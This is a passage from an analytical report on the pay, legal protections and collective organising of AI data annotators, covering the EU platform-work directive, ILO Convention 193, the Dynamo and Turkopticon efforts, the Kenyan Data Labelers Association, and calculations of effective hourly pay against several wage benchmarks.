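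Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, reports that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia implemented the directive by the deadline. Malta and Cyprus already had laws on platform workers' status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of the directive. Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers*, reports unions' warnings that some governments plan to weaken their existing labour laws.

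The EU can fine governments that are late in implementing its directives. In 2025 its Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million for delay in implementing a directive on whistle-blowers. That is a modest sum for Germany, and none of it goes to the workers whose protection was delayed.

Existing law can still have some force in the meantime. Simet and Bacciarelli report that in August 2026 Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for using automated systems to dismiss drivers. Spanish authorities are seeking about €450 million in fines and contributions from the delivery company Glovo, after the country's Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that its couriers were employees. These sums are far larger than Scale AI's settlement, but the cases concern many drivers and couriers whom local inspectors can easily see. Annotators are scattered and work indoors, so inspectors may not know they exist.

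The presumption doesn't help much if a subcontractor already employs the worker. In *Employees without Employers*, Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) discuss this problem in German food delivery and support a ban on subcontracted labour there. The Bundesrat, which represents Germany's states, has suggested requiring platforms to employ their workers directly. An annotator at a vendor is in a similar position, since the vendor employs her but someone else controls the budget and can cancel the project.

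Most annotators live outside the EU and gain nothing directly from the directive, even if they work for a European platform. According to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026), platforms must declare work in the country where people do it, which for an annotator in Nairobi is Kenya.

### Whether stricter laws would drive the work away

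Critics of binding rules worry that if the rules make annotation more expensive in Kenya, clients will go to Uganda, and Kenyan annotators will have better rights but fewer jobs. Annotation is easier to move than delivery work, because an AI developer can send the same street photos to annotators in Milan or Dhaka, while a delivery company can't move its Milan deliveries to another city.

Some companies may not need to move the work. A platform can specify in its terms that the law of a distant place applies and that courts there will hear any dispute. An annotator in Medellín with a $40 claim is unlikely to hire a lawyer in San Francisco. Under Article 19 of the convention, the law of the place where the annotator works should "preferably" apply. That wording is weak, and the article also allows exceptions in national law and international agreements and takes the contract into account.

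De Stefano argues that courts should read Article 19 together with Article 21, which requires easy access to dispute resolution and effective remedies. On that reading, a court should disregard a clause that makes a small claim too expensive to bring. This seems the most sensible way to make the two articles work together, but no court has yet had to decide the question.

Article 19 does not stop a client from hiring different people in a cheaper country. Evidence of employers' power over pay is a good answer to the general worry about job losses, but it does not rule out this kind of move. A client who could still make a profit after a pay rise can make a larger one by hiring in another country at the old rate, so the difference in cost between countries matters more to this objection than whether the client can afford to pay.

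Wide ratification would narrow the differences in workers' rights between countries, but not necessarily in wages, since Article 10 relies on each country's own minimum. The ILO's *How will the new convention n°193 promote decent work in the platform economy?* points to a resolution, adopted with the convention, on international cooperation when platforms operate across borders. Cooperation is harder with governments that haven't ratified, and if India and Bangladesh didn't ratify, clients could still find plenty of annotators outside the convention.

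The risk also depends on the task. Work such as outlining cars is easy to move. It is much harder to move work that involves judging whether a chatbot's Swahili sounds natural or its advice on American tax law is correct, and a vendor with trained staff can take months to replace. Clients also care about more than cost, since Meta and Google have both used contractors with staff in rich countries when they could have found cheaper workers elsewhere.

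Whether clients leave also depends on which rule a country adopts. A client is unlikely to leave because a platform has to explain why it closed an account or pay for approved work on time. A minimum wage for self-employed annotators would cost much more, especially if it covered time spent looking for tasks. The objection is therefore a poor reason to oppose the convention as a whole, though it does justify caution about a high pay floor in one country. Laws that make clients check conditions at their suppliers abroad would be harder to escape by moving work to another country, because they apply to the client wherever the annotators live.

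No study seems to have measured how much annotation work has moved in response to labour law. Italy has implemented the EU directive and Germany has missed the deadline, so researchers could compare the hours of paid annotation available in the two countries before and after Italy's law took effect. Platforms that expect Germany to follow may see little point in moving work there, so a small effect would not prove that the risk is as small for countries outside the EU. The comparison should also cover earnings, since annotators could be better off with fewer hours if each hour paid enough more.

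## The view that annotators should set standards collectively

Some annotators and researchers think annotators should write the standards for their own work, or at least negotiate them, through associations, unions or cooperatives. Annotators did not write the Partnership on AI's rules or the ILO convention, although the Partnership invited labour organisations to its workshops and workers' delegates held a quarter of the votes on the convention.

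One reason for this view is that annotators notice problems other people wouldn't think to look for. A survey on Mechanical Turk often ends with a code, which the worker enters to prove they finished. Guidelines published by Turkopticon (2014), an organisation of Mechanical Turk workers, describe requesters whose software failed to save the codes it had generated. The requesters then rejected large numbers of people for entering the wrong code. An ethics board could review such a study carefully without asking how the codes are stored.

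Clients may not know that a task is going badly. In a survey of 160 American data workers, reported in the Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, 87 per cent said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for.

A company can also withdraw standards it adopted voluntarily whenever it likes, as Tinkogroup could with its new policy on employment status. Amazon went further and closed Mechanical Turk on 30 September 2026. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026), an organiser who had relied on the platform as a full-time job, recalls that the news broke on 25 August and that most workers she met heard it from one another. She says Amazon emailed everyone two days later, leaving people about a month to replace the income. An agreement with workers probably couldn't have kept the platform open, but it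 could have required longer notice.

An economic argument also supports setting standards collectively. Dube and colleagues found that requesters on Mechanical Turk could cut pay and lose hardly any workers. If workers could refuse a bad rate together, a requester who cut pay would lose far more of them.

### How Mechanical Turk workers wrote the Dynamo guidelines

The best-documented attempt by annotators to write their own standards began after an academic researcher experimented on them in 2014. The researcher planted fake requesters and reviews on Turkopticon, which was then mainly a site where workers rated requesters. Workers spent at least 50 hours over two days trying to find out who was responsible. An ethics board had approved the study, and the workers concluded that such boards didn't understand how research could harm workers.

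Salehi, Irani and colleagues (2015) describe in *We Are Dynamo* how they spent more than a year talking to workers before launching Dynamo, a website where workers could organise. Many workers were afraid that Amazon would suspend them for taking part, so they joined with a single-use code, which they received for completing a small task on Mechanical Turk. The task was open only to people with more than 100 approved tasks. Dynamo kept no record of which worker had which account, and members used random names such as "light_dragonfly".

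A member could propose an idea in 140 characters, and it became a campaign if it got 25 votes in favour and more for than against. In six months 470 workers registered. They discussed 22 ideas, two of which became campaigns: a set of guidelines for academic requesters and a series of letters to Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive.

The guidelines nearly failed. Enthusiasm faded within weeks, and the draft sat half-finished until one worker spent 20 hours completing it. Then two workers fell out over whether requesters could ask people to download software, and the research team had to propose a deadline for settling it. When nobody wrote the section on what to do about violations, the researchers drafted it themselves. Some workers were angry because they thought the draft limited their options, and the researchers backed down on the disputed parts.

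The finished document asks academic requesters to:

- give their names and institution, and an email address for the ethics board, since phone calls may cost workers money
- estimate how long a careful newcomer would need
- pay at least 10 cents a minute, and pay for screening surveys
- approve work quickly, generally within seven days
- reject work only as a last resort, and never just because most other workers gave a different answer
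- avoid blocking people merely to stop them taking a survey twice, because Amazon may suspend workers whom requesters block

The rule about majorities is a good example of what annotators can add. If three people label a sarcastic review and two miss the sarcasm, a requester who follows the majority will reject the only correct answer.

The pay rule is less impressive, because ten cents a minute is $6 an hour, which was below the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. According to the guidelines, workers' own ideas of fair pay ranged from $6 to $22 an hour, so the authors set the floor at the bottom of that range, though they added that there were excellent arguments for paying more. Annotators who write their own standard can therefore set pay below the minimum they would be legally owed as employees.

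### What became of the guidelines

The guidelines collected signatures from 171 workers and 45 researchers, and at least one academic recommended them to survey participants. Amazon later referred new requesters to them on its Mechanical Turk blog. But Amazon also closed the requester account that Dynamo used to hand out its codes, which made it harder for workers to join.

The guidelines were voluntary. Turkopticon suggests that workers complain first to the researcher, then to the ethics board and, in serious cases, to the researcher's colleagues. This puts some pressure on academics, who care about their reputation at work, but much less on an anonymous company.

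It's hard to tell how much requesters changed. Shmueli and colleagues found that researchers used Mechanical Turk for 80 per cent of the crowdsourced tasks in language-processing papers from 2015 to 2020. Seventeen per cent of the papers discussed pay, fewer than one might expect if the guidelines had become normal practice. But the guidelines asked researchers to pay fairly, not to write about it, so some may have followed them without saying so.

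The published text dates from October 2014, although Turkopticon says it is working on an update. The advice on Amazon's blocking system has little use now that Mechanical Turk is gone, but the rules on time estimates and screening surveys would work on any platform.

### The organisations that exist now

Ephantus Kanyugi, who told AFP about the crime-scene photographs, helped found Kenya's Data Labelers Association. According to WageIndicator's *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers*, he and nine other data workers formed a group at the end of 2023. They wanted to set up a trade union but found this difficult in Kenya, so they launched an association in early 2025 instead. Computer Weekly's *Kenyan AI workers form Data Labelers Association* reports that 339 people joined in the first week and that the association had 800 members within a few months. The founders had an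 unusual advantage in that they still had contact details for thousands of annotators from their work as trainers.

The association wants companies to accept a code of conduct. AFP (2025) reports that this would include an employment contract with "equitable pay", freedom of association, breaks, and psychological support for people who see harmful content. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the association also wants better benefits and an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements. Its secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, used to spend eight hours a day annotating pornography frame by frame, and developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder.

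A vendor could adopt most of this code immediately, but it is less clear who would sign the employment contract of someone who labels images for five platforms at once. That may be one reason the association also campaigns for legislation. The Standard (2026) reports that the association joined content moderators, gig workers and other Kenyan groups in pressing for the ILO convention during the final negotiations.

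In the United States, the Alphabet Workers Union, part of the much larger Communications Workers of America, organises people who rate search results and AI answers for Google, often through contractors. Its report with the advocacy group TechEquity calls on AI companies and their contractors to let data workers organise and bargain without fear of breaking non-disclosure agreements. Annotators will struggle to agree on what is wrong with their tasks if they can't describe them to each other.

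Annotators have also begun to work with content moderators abroad. SUPERRR Lab's *Data workers demand safe and fair conditions* describes a meeting where members of the Kenyan association and the founders of the African Content Moderators Union compared experiences with German moderators and works council members. (A works council is a body that employees elect to represent them within a company.) They found common problems, including low wages, outsourcing and poor health protection, and drew up joint demands for companies and policymakers. Such an alliance could make it harder for clients to keep standards low by threatening to move work to another country, but only if it also included workers in the countries where the work might go next.

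The Data Workers' Inquiry helps annotators and moderators research their own conditions. They choose the questions, investigate their own workplaces and publish what they find. Asia wrote an account of his work for it, and the association's founders say talking to the project gave them "clarity and confidence". Because so many annotators can't speak openly, one person's account is useful for showing outside researchers what to ask about, though it can't show how common a problem is.

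### What happened when participants helped to design the labels

Annotators could also have a say in the task itself. *Reimagining Data Work* (Gao, Cruxên and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 79 people from 35 countries who worked together on a dataset of news reports about feminicide, the killing of women because of their gender. The participants were activists, journalists and researchers with relevant expertise. They labelled harmful reporting practices, such as blaming the victim, and good ones, such as placing a murder in the context of wider violence against women.

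The project began in December 2024 with an online workshop in English, Spanish and Portuguese. The researchers had drafted a list of labels, and participants discussed articles in small groups and suggested changes. Participants pointed out that photographs can mislead readers as much as words do, so the researchers added images to the task. Participants also proposed a label for passive sentences that excuse the perpetrator.

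The English list gave "passionate outburst" as an example of sensational language, but participants read the Spanish translation as *crimen pasional*, a phrase people have long used to excuse such murders. Participants also disagreed about whether a report should give the exact location of a crime. The researchers therefore held separate workshops in Spanish and English in 2025 and grouped people by region.

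Gao and colleagues conclude that annotators need enough shared context to have a useful discussion, and that a group can reach "tactical consensus", meaning agreement on labels for a practical purpose without settling every disagreement. They also found it hard to pay people properly without turning the collaboration into a transaction.

Participants received $60 for a preparatory session and a two-hour workshop, or $100 if they led a group. Afterwards, 28 of them annotated between one and 60 articles each, for a base payment of $40 plus up to $150. Someone who annotated 60 articles could have earned at most $190, or a little over $3 an article. Whether that was good pay depends on how long each article took.

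The study is decent evidence that annotators can improve a labelling scheme when researchers listen to them, but much weaker evidence about commercial annotation. The participants already cared about the subject, and many had ties to the researchers' network. Someone who has to label 500 product photos by the evening may not want a two-hour discussion about the categories unless the client pays for it. The researchers also didn't compare their dataset with one made by ordinary crowdworkers, so it's hard to say how much the workshops improved the labels.

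### Being consulted, bargaining and governing

Gao and colleagues gave participants a lot of influence, but the research team analysed the discussions and revised the labels. Consultation like this can fix a bad instruction quickly, and a sensible client should want it, but the client can ignore what workers say. Appen's elected forum gives workers a regular way to raise problems, yet Fairwork did not award the company the further point for collective bargaining or democratic governance.

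In bargaining, the company needs the workers' agreement. The workers can offer something the company wants, such as a commitment to finish a project on time, and can refuse to work if talks fail. Once both sides sign, the company can't drop the terms just because a new manager dislikes them.

In a cooperative, the annotators own the business. They elect its managers, choose its clients and decide how to divide the revenue. One of the ideas on Dynamo was a worker-run alternative to Mechanical Turk, but it wasn't one of the two that became campaigns. Turkopticon, an advocacy group, has been under workers' control since 2019. Irani, who co-founded it, writes in *Turkopticon* (2025) that only Mechanical Turk workers could vote on its key decisions. Amazon still governed the platform they worked on.

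Ownership wouldn't end annotators' dependence on clients either. Cheaper vendors could still undercut a cooperative that paid a living wage, and a client could still cancel a project after two days, as Katya's did.

### Why bargaining is difficult

Most of the workers who spoke to Salehi and colleagues thought a union on Mechanical Turk was impractical. New people joined every day, some stayed only for days, and a job could last a few minutes. Workers had no way to contact everyone else on the platform. Years later, Turkopticon still could not contact everyone. It identified hundreds of suspensions linked to one payment problem, but an organiser told Computer Weekly that others had probably lost their accounts without ever hearing of the group.

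Clients can also replace annotators quickly. If 50 people in Nairobi stop outlining cars, a platform can offer the same images to 50 people in Dhaka that afternoon. Specialists have more bargaining power, since a client can't easily find several hundred experienced lawyers overnight. But Katya's project would have ended before she and her colleagues could elect anyone to speak for them.

Fear of retaliation makes organising harder still. Kanyugi says most members of the Kenyan association keep their membership secret because they are afraid of what platforms might do. Irani quotes a worker who knew of a critic who had left bad reviews of a requester and contacted the requester's ethics board. According to the worker, the requester found her real name and threatened to report her to the authorities for harassment.

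Much of the evidence that companies retaliate against annotators who organise comes from workers' fears or second-hand stories, so it doesn't show how often companies do this. Fear can stop people from organising even if retaliation is rare. When a platform can close an account without giving a reason, a worker who suspects retaliation has little chance of proving it.

### Whom an association represents

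An association that speaks for annotators may have heard from only a few of them. Mechanical Turk once had more than 500,000 registered workers, and 171 signed the guidelines. Many of the registered workers were surely inactive, but the signatories were a small group who had the time and interest to take part. The Kenyan association's secrecy protects its members but makes it hard for outsiders to check whom it represents.

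Annotators also want different things. Some Mechanical Turk workers worried that higher wages would mean fewer jobs, and one feared that publicity would lead to new laws that threatened the existence of crowdwork. Others valued their independence and didn't want anyone to speak for them. A full-time worker in West Virginia and a student in Cairo might reasonably disagree about whether to accept less work at a higher rate.

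Turkopticon's organisers surveyed workers in 2020 and started with a complaint that nearly all of them shared, the mass rejection of completed work. They put off discussing a minimum rate because they expected bitter arguments. This was a sensible way to build trust, but it left the most important question about pay unanswered.

Annotators should still have a say, because an ethics board or a client's legal department represents them even less than an association does. But associations should say how many members they have, how they choose their leaders and which groups they haven't reached.

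### How competition law can forbid bargaining

Suppose 500 annotators agree that none of them will label an image for less than 20 cents. If they are employees, this is ordinary collective bargaining. But Irani explains that American antitrust law treats independent contractors like companies, so self-employed annotators who negotiate a single contract risk accusations of price-fixing.

A platform that classifies its annotators as self-employed can therefore avoid paying the minimum wage and make it legally risky for them to bargain for one. They could challenge the classification in court, but Irani notes that such cases can take years or even decades. Legislators could solve the problem sooner by letting self-employed people who have little power over their rates bargain collectively.

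The law allows other kinds of collective action, such as publishing research, reviewing requesters and campaigning for better laws. The Dynamo guidelines probably carried less risk than a binding agreement, since the people who signed them didn't promise to turn down lower-paid work.

### What annotators have won

The clearest victories so far concern individual accounts. Krista Pawloski, a Turkopticon organiser, writes in In These Times' *What the End of Amazon's MTurk Tells Us About Today's AI Race* that the group helped more than 1,000 workers fix mistaken suspensions. In one case, which Turkopticon counts as a win, suspended workers met online and realised they had all done the same task, and an organiser then contacted the requester.

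Getting Amazon to change its rules was much harder. Turkopticon's organisers, backed by a few thousand signatures, spent three years asking it to limit the damage from mass rejections. Irani reports that Amazon met and corresponded with them but took no concrete action.

Formal agreements are harder to find than reinstated accounts. No platform that Fairwork rated in 2025 earned the point for collective governance. Agreements look more achievable in vendors' offices, because the staff are often employees who know each other and whom a client can't replace quickly. But a vendor can easily get rid of organisers whose contracts last less than six months, so annotators may have to make longer contracts one of their first demands.

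## How much pay is fair, and for which hours

Turkopticon's organisers put off discussing a minimum rate. To set one, they would have had to agree on which hours count as well as on an amount. For example, if a platform promises $10 an hour, they would have had to decide whether the half hour someone spends looking for the work counts as paid time.

### The effective hourly rate

The effective hourly rate counts everything an annotator does for the money:

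effective hourly rate = (accepted pay − costs) ÷ all working time

Accepted pay is what the annotator receives for approved work. Costs include mobile data, software and withdrawal fees. Working time also includes unpaid work, such as searching for tasks and taking qualification tests.

Suppose a requester offers 60 tasks at 60 cents each and advertises that each takes three minutes. At 20 tasks an hour, that's $12. But the tasks actually take four minutes each, and the requester rejects five of them. The annotator also spends 80 unpaid minutes on searching and tests, and $2 on mobile data and fees. The rate falls step by step:

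| What the calculation includes | Hourly rate |
|---|---|
| The advertised three minutes a task | $12.00 |
| The real four minutes a task | $9.00 |
| Five rejected tasks | $8.25 |
| 80 minutes of searching and tests | $6.19 |
| $2 of costs | $5.81 |

She earns $31 for five hours and 20 minutes, less than half the advertised rate. The bad time estimate and the unpaid time each cut her rate by a quarter, and the rejections cut it by about 8 per cent. To raise her pay to the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, the requester would have to pay about 74 cents for each accepted task, or 68 cents if it paid for all 60.

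### Which hours should count

The Partnership on AI's guidelines count training and checking as work, but don't mention searching for tasks. If a qualification test took 20 of the 80 unpaid minutes in the example and searching took the other 60, a client who counted only the test would calculate pay of $7.15 an hour instead of $5.81.

Searching for tasks is part of the work, and requesters can cover that time by paying more per task. There are decent reasons not to pay for it by the minute. Some people browse tasks while watching television, a platform that paid for browsing would attract people who log in just to browse, and no single requester causes the search. The case for paying by the minute is much stronger when a vendor tells its staff to stay at their computers until work arrives, because the vendor controls that time.

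Time limits can also turn paid work into unpaid work. A worker at Telus, a vendor that rates content for Google, told the Communications Workers of America that they had five minutes to check a YouTube video that might last three hours. Anyone who took ten minutes was paid for five. A former Outlier annotator said they had two hours to make a chatbot misbehave and earned nothing if they failed. That seems clearly unfair, because the client learns something useful even when the attempts fail.

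Even a careful time estimate leaves some people below the target rate. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), a study of how people judge a system's behaviour, aimed for $15 an hour and set payments from the median time in a pilot. One experiment paid $5, which implies a median of 20 minutes. But half the people in a pilot take at least the median time, and someone who needed 30 minutes would have earned $10 an hour. A requester could avoid most of this underpayment by basing payments on a slower participant's time, or by topping up anyone who falls below the target.

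### How $5.81 compares with five benchmarks

Whether $5.81 an hour is fair depends heavily on the standard and the place. The Philippine figures below are for the region around Imus, where Appen has its office, and assume an eight-hour day.

| Benchmark | Hourly amount | Does $5.81 meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Median on Mechanical Turk, 2021 | $2.83 | Yes |
| Prolific's recommended rate | £9, about $12 | No, though the advertised rate does |
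| US federal minimum wage | $7.25 | No |
| Minimum wage around Imus | About $1.20 | Yes |
| Living wage estimate around Imus | About $2.46 | Yes, with full-time work |

The going rate is an easy standard to meet. The annotator in the example earns twice the Mechanical Turk median reported in *Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work* (Toxtli et al., 2021). But requesters on Mechanical Turk had so much power over pay that the going rate there was probably well below a competitive one.

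Workers name much higher figures. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) reports that the average rate they considered acceptable for taking part in a long-running study was about $13 an hour on Mechanical Turk, $10.50 on Prolific and $8.50 on Toloka. Workers may ask for more in a survey than they would insist on in practice, and their answers may partly reflect the pay they have come to expect on each platform.

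A platform can set its own floor. *In Crowd Veritas* explains that Prolific makes requesters estimate how long a task will take and derives a minimum payment from the estimate, whereas Mechanical Turk and Toloka let requesters offer a fixed sum per task. Prolific's approach is better, but if the estimate is too low, the minimum payment will be too. The requester in the example could satisfy any floor up to $12 by claiming that the tasks take three minutes. The platform could fix this by checking how long people really took and billing the requester for the difference.

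A minimum rate also leaves researchers a lot of room to decide what to pay. *From Text to Trust* (2025) paid people on Prolific a median of $8.30 an hour to predict incomes and reoffending with help from an AI system. *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (2026) paid American workers on the same platform about $25 an hour to compare how long different tasks take.

NeurIPS's documents are unclear about whose minimum wage authors must pay. The code of ethics refers to the annotators' region, but the guidance in the authors' checklist refers to the country of the "data collector", which seems to mean the researcher. An American team that hires people in Imus, Philippines, would owe about $1.20 an hour if the annotators' location sets the wage, and at least $7.25 if the researchers' location does. NeurIPS should specify which location applies.

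The Partnership on AI's standard is the living wage where the annotator lives. This has the clearest moral basis of the five because it starts from what people need, but it assumes a full week of work. Someone in Imus who earned $5.81 an hour and found 12.3 hours of work a week, the average in the Egyptian survey, would make about $71, less than the $98 that the living wage estimate implies for a five-day week.

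A client could also pay annotators a share of the value they help to create, which fits Kates's argument that employer and worker bake the cake together. Mercor's contractors receive roughly two-thirds of its revenue, but that revenue is what AI developers pay Mercor, and outsiders can't see what the data is worth to the developers. A share also doesn't guarantee a decent wage, since two-thirds of a very low price is still very low, so it makes more sense as an addition to a living wage than as a replacement.

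### Whether a living wage supports one earner or a family

Appen and Fairwork disagreed about how to apply a living wage to the office in Imus. Appen paid its annotators there a basic rate of about 644 pesos a day, or 743 pesos ($12.73) including allowances for rice, laundry and clothing. The regional minimum wage was 560 pesos. The living wage was 1,146 pesos in February 2025, according to the IBON Foundation, a Philippine research organisation.

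Appen's managers argued that a family's combined income should count towards the 1,146 pesos. Fairwork asked the IBON Foundation, which recommended applying the figure to each earner because nobody can estimate how many earners each family has. Fairwork followed that advice and withheld the point.

Appen's argument has some basis. The foundation calls its figures a "family living wage", and a family in which two people each earn 743 pesos a day has 1,486 pesos, well above 1,146. Some other living wage methods divide a family's costs by an estimated number of earners.

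The result depends heavily on that estimate. With 1.5 earners per family, each would need 764 pesos a day. Appen's 743 pesos falls just short, although the extra month's salary that Philippine law requires would take it just over. With one earner, Appen's pay covers about 65 per cent of what the family needs. Some families, such as those of single parents, have only one earner, so a company that assumes 1.5 should at least check how its own staff live.

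In Fairwork's survey of the Imus staff, only 5 per cent of respondents said they never worried about covering their living costs, while 36 per cent worried most of the time and 21 per cent always. One parent said the pay didn't cover the family's bills, so another job was necessary. These answers make it hard to believe that 743 pesos is enough for most of the people who earn it, though they don't settle how to define a living wage.

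### Whether annotators everywhere should earn the same rate

A living wage varies from place to place, so a client who follows the Partnership on AI's guidance will pay people different amounts for the same work. Many annotators resent this. *Data Work in Egypt* quotes one worker as saying that "tasks that pay here 20$ pay overseas 450$". Nobody seems to have checked that comparison, but the complaint doesn't depend on the exact numbers, because an outline of a pedestrian is worth the same to a car company whether someone drew it in Cairo or Chicago.

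Equal pay would also remove one reason to move work to wherever people will accept the lowest pay. Filipino annotators told The Washington Post that pay on Remotasks plunged in 2021, around the time the platform expanded to India and Venezuela. According to a passage reprinted in The Tynan Files, pay on some projects fell from $10 a task to less than one cent. The timing is what one would expect if annotators in different countries were competing for the same tasks, though it doesn't prove that the expansion caused the cuts.

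The same wage is worth much more in some countries than in others. Full-time work at $7.25 an hour pays about $1,250 a month, which is more than six times the average Egyptian salary of roughly $195 but very little in Chicago. A single rate low enough for clients to accept everywhere might be useless to Americans, while one high enough for Americans might lead clients to stop hiring Egyptians. A client who saves nothing by hiring in Cairo may prefer annotators who share its language and working hours, so equal pay could take work away from people who need it badly.

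Location doesn't explain all of the differences in pay. *The AI Training Rate Card*, which the job board AITraining.jobs compiles from platforms' advertisements, compares median advertised rates. In early December 2026, Surge AI advertised a median of $300 an hour for work in law, medicine and finance, while Welo Data advertised $12. The two hire partly in different countries, but even among jobs open to Americans, Surge AI's median was 12.5 times the lowest, $24 at Volga Partners. The category is broad, so some of this gap must reflect different jobs. Still, differences in living costs between countries can't justify a platform paying one American far less than another for similar work.

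Paying the same amount per task wouldn't produce equal hourly pay, either. In Toxtli and colleagues' study, the typical American worker spent about 23 per cent of her working time on unpaid activities, compared with 45 per cent for the typical Indian worker. If both earned 60 cents for a four-minute task, the American would make about $6.90 an hour, counting unpaid time, and the Indian about $4.95.

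The local living wage is a reasonable minimum, but meeting it is a poor reason never to pay more. A client who pays an annotator in Cairo enough to live on has met one obligation, but still needs a reason to pay her less than a colleague in Chicago doing the same task on the same project. Her willingness to accept less is a weak reason, because clients have so much power over what people accept.

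### What annotators earned on Mechanical Turk

The best measurements of effective pay come from Mechanical Turk. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2017) used records from a browser plugin that showed workers what tasks really paid per hour. The plugin logged 3.8 million tasks by 2,676 workers between September 2014 and January 2017.

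The median worker earned between $1.77 and $2.11 an hour, depending on the method for counting overlapping tasks and the time between tasks. Only about 4 per cent earned more than the federal minimum wage of $7.25.

The average requester, however, paid $11.58 an hour. Both figures can be right because the average gives a professor who posts one survey the same weight as a company that posts hundreds of thousands of tasks. One requester posted 405,709 tasks in the data, while 3,667 posted one each. Low pay was much more common among tasks than among requesters, so a campaign that persuaded most requesters to pay fairly could still miss most of the work.

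Pay also depended on the type of task. Transcribing images paid a median of $1.13 an hour, whereas evaluating videos paid $10.30.

Hara and colleagues found that workers lost more time to unfinished tasks than to rejections or searching. Workers returned about 13 per cent of tasks without submitting them, and these took up 45,778 hours, nearly a third of all time spent on tasks. The data doesn't show why people gave up, though bad instructions and broken pages are plausible reasons. The total may overstate the time lost, because a few very long tasks account for much of it, and some of those may have been pages left open while workers did something else. The median unfinished task took 28 seconds, but the mean was over six minutes.

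Requesters rejected only 0.6 per cent of the tasks whose outcome the plugin recorded, but it recorded outcomes for fewer than a third of tasks. Workers may also have returned tasks because a rejection could lower their approval rating and shut them out of other work.

The people who installed the plugin weren't a random sample. They cared enough about hourly pay to track it, so they may have been better than average at finding good tasks, or more dissatisfied with their earnings.

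Toxtli and colleagues studied unpaid work more closely by having a hundred workers install a plugin that detected when they were searching, previewing tasks, messaging requesters or checking their earnings. Together the workers completed 40,903 tasks over a week. The median worker spent an hour and seven minutes a day on paid tasks and 33 minutes on unpaid work. Counting the unpaid time reduced median pay from $3.76 an hour to $2.83.

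On those figures, a requester would have had to raise the rate per task by about a third to cover unpaid time. That would be a practical way to pay for searching without paying anyone to sit and browse. The plugin tracked unpaid work only on Mechanical Turk itself, so it missed the time many workers spent looking for good tasks on forums.

An earlier survey, cited in *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), found 18 minutes of unpaid work for every paid hour. That is somewhat less than Toxtli and colleagues measured, but both findings suggest unpaid work was a normal part of the job.

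### What annotators earned in 2025 and 2026

No recent study matches these logs, so newer figures rely mostly on what annotators remember. A Communications Workers of America survey conducted from April to July 2025 found a median wage of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, mainly food aid and Medicaid.

Independent contractors reported a median of $20.50 an hour, almost the same as full-time employees and well above the $14.60 that part-time employees reported. But the contractors' rate left out more unpaid work, because 56 per cent of them received no pay for training, compared with 10 per cent of full-time employees. Of all respondents, 53 per cent said they weren't paid for qualification tests.

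Two-thirds of respondents also spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26 per cent spent more than eight. Only 30 per cent were paid when there were no tasks. Someone on the median wage who waited eight unpaid hours a week would earn an effective rate of about $11.76 an hour. Only 22 respondents had worked out their effective rate, and 73 per cent of them believed it had been below the minimum wage at some point.

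The survey is good evidence that these problems exist in the United States, but weaker evidence of how common they are. The organisers recruited people through social media and worker networks, which probably reached more people with complaints than a random sample would.

Outlier workers' hourly pay depends heavily on which hours they count. Eliza Partika, a freelance journalist in California, told Nieman Lab that most of her projects paid $17 to $20 an hour and that the income was "incredibly helpful". AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* reports much lower estimates from workers who counted all their unpaid work. One in Portugal estimated about $4 an hour, one in the United States less than $5, and one in Germany $7. These are only a few people's estimates and may be too low, but they don't contradict Partika's figures, which were the rates her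 projects paid.

AlgorithmWatch also found Outlier advertisements in the UK that offered less than the minimum wage of £12.21 an hour and warned of lower rates during induction. The minimum wage doesn't cover genuinely self-employed people, and Convention No. 193 wouldn't necessarily change that.

Pay is much lower in Egypt. *Data Work in Egypt* reports average pay of $1.22 an hour and $58.76 a month, which is less than half the monthly minimum wage of about $147. But workers earned that from only 12.3 hours of work a week. For a 48-hour week, the minimum wage comes to about 70 cents an hour, so annotation paid more per hour on average than the legal minimum. The bigger problem was that people couldn't earn a full income from it.

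The report also says that hourly rates have been "frozen" since an ILO survey in 2018. That survey found an average of $4.43 across 75 countries, so comparing it with $1.22 in Egypt doesn't show whether Egyptian rates have changed.

Workers also had difficulty withdrawing their pay. One Egyptian worker's pay stayed with the platform Clickworker for 39 days before moving to PayPal, and the worker then had to wait until the start of the next month to receive it on a card. Opening the card cost 120 Egyptian pounds, about two hours' pay at the average rate. The effective hourly rate can include the fee but not the wait, which matters a lot to someone whose rent is due. It also doesn't show how much income varies. When the researchers grouped people by how much their earnings had fluctuated over three months, the largest group had the most extreme swings.

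Surveys of data workers would be far more useful if they asked for exact hours and pay over one recent week, including unpaid time. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) asked workers to choose from ranges of weekly hours and monthly pay, so someone who chose 40 to 60 hours and $200 to $300 could be earning anywhere from about 77 cents to $1.73 an hour.

### What experts earn, and how long it lasts

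Advertised rates for professionals are much higher. In October 2026 recruiters were offering attorneys $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026), a column republished by Advisor Perspectives, describes even higher pay for the top earners.

Most experts shouldn't expect that. AITraining.jobs found 3,988 open jobs with a stated hourly rate on 4 December 2026, and the median depended heavily on the platform:

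| Field | Highest platform median | Lowest platform median |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) |

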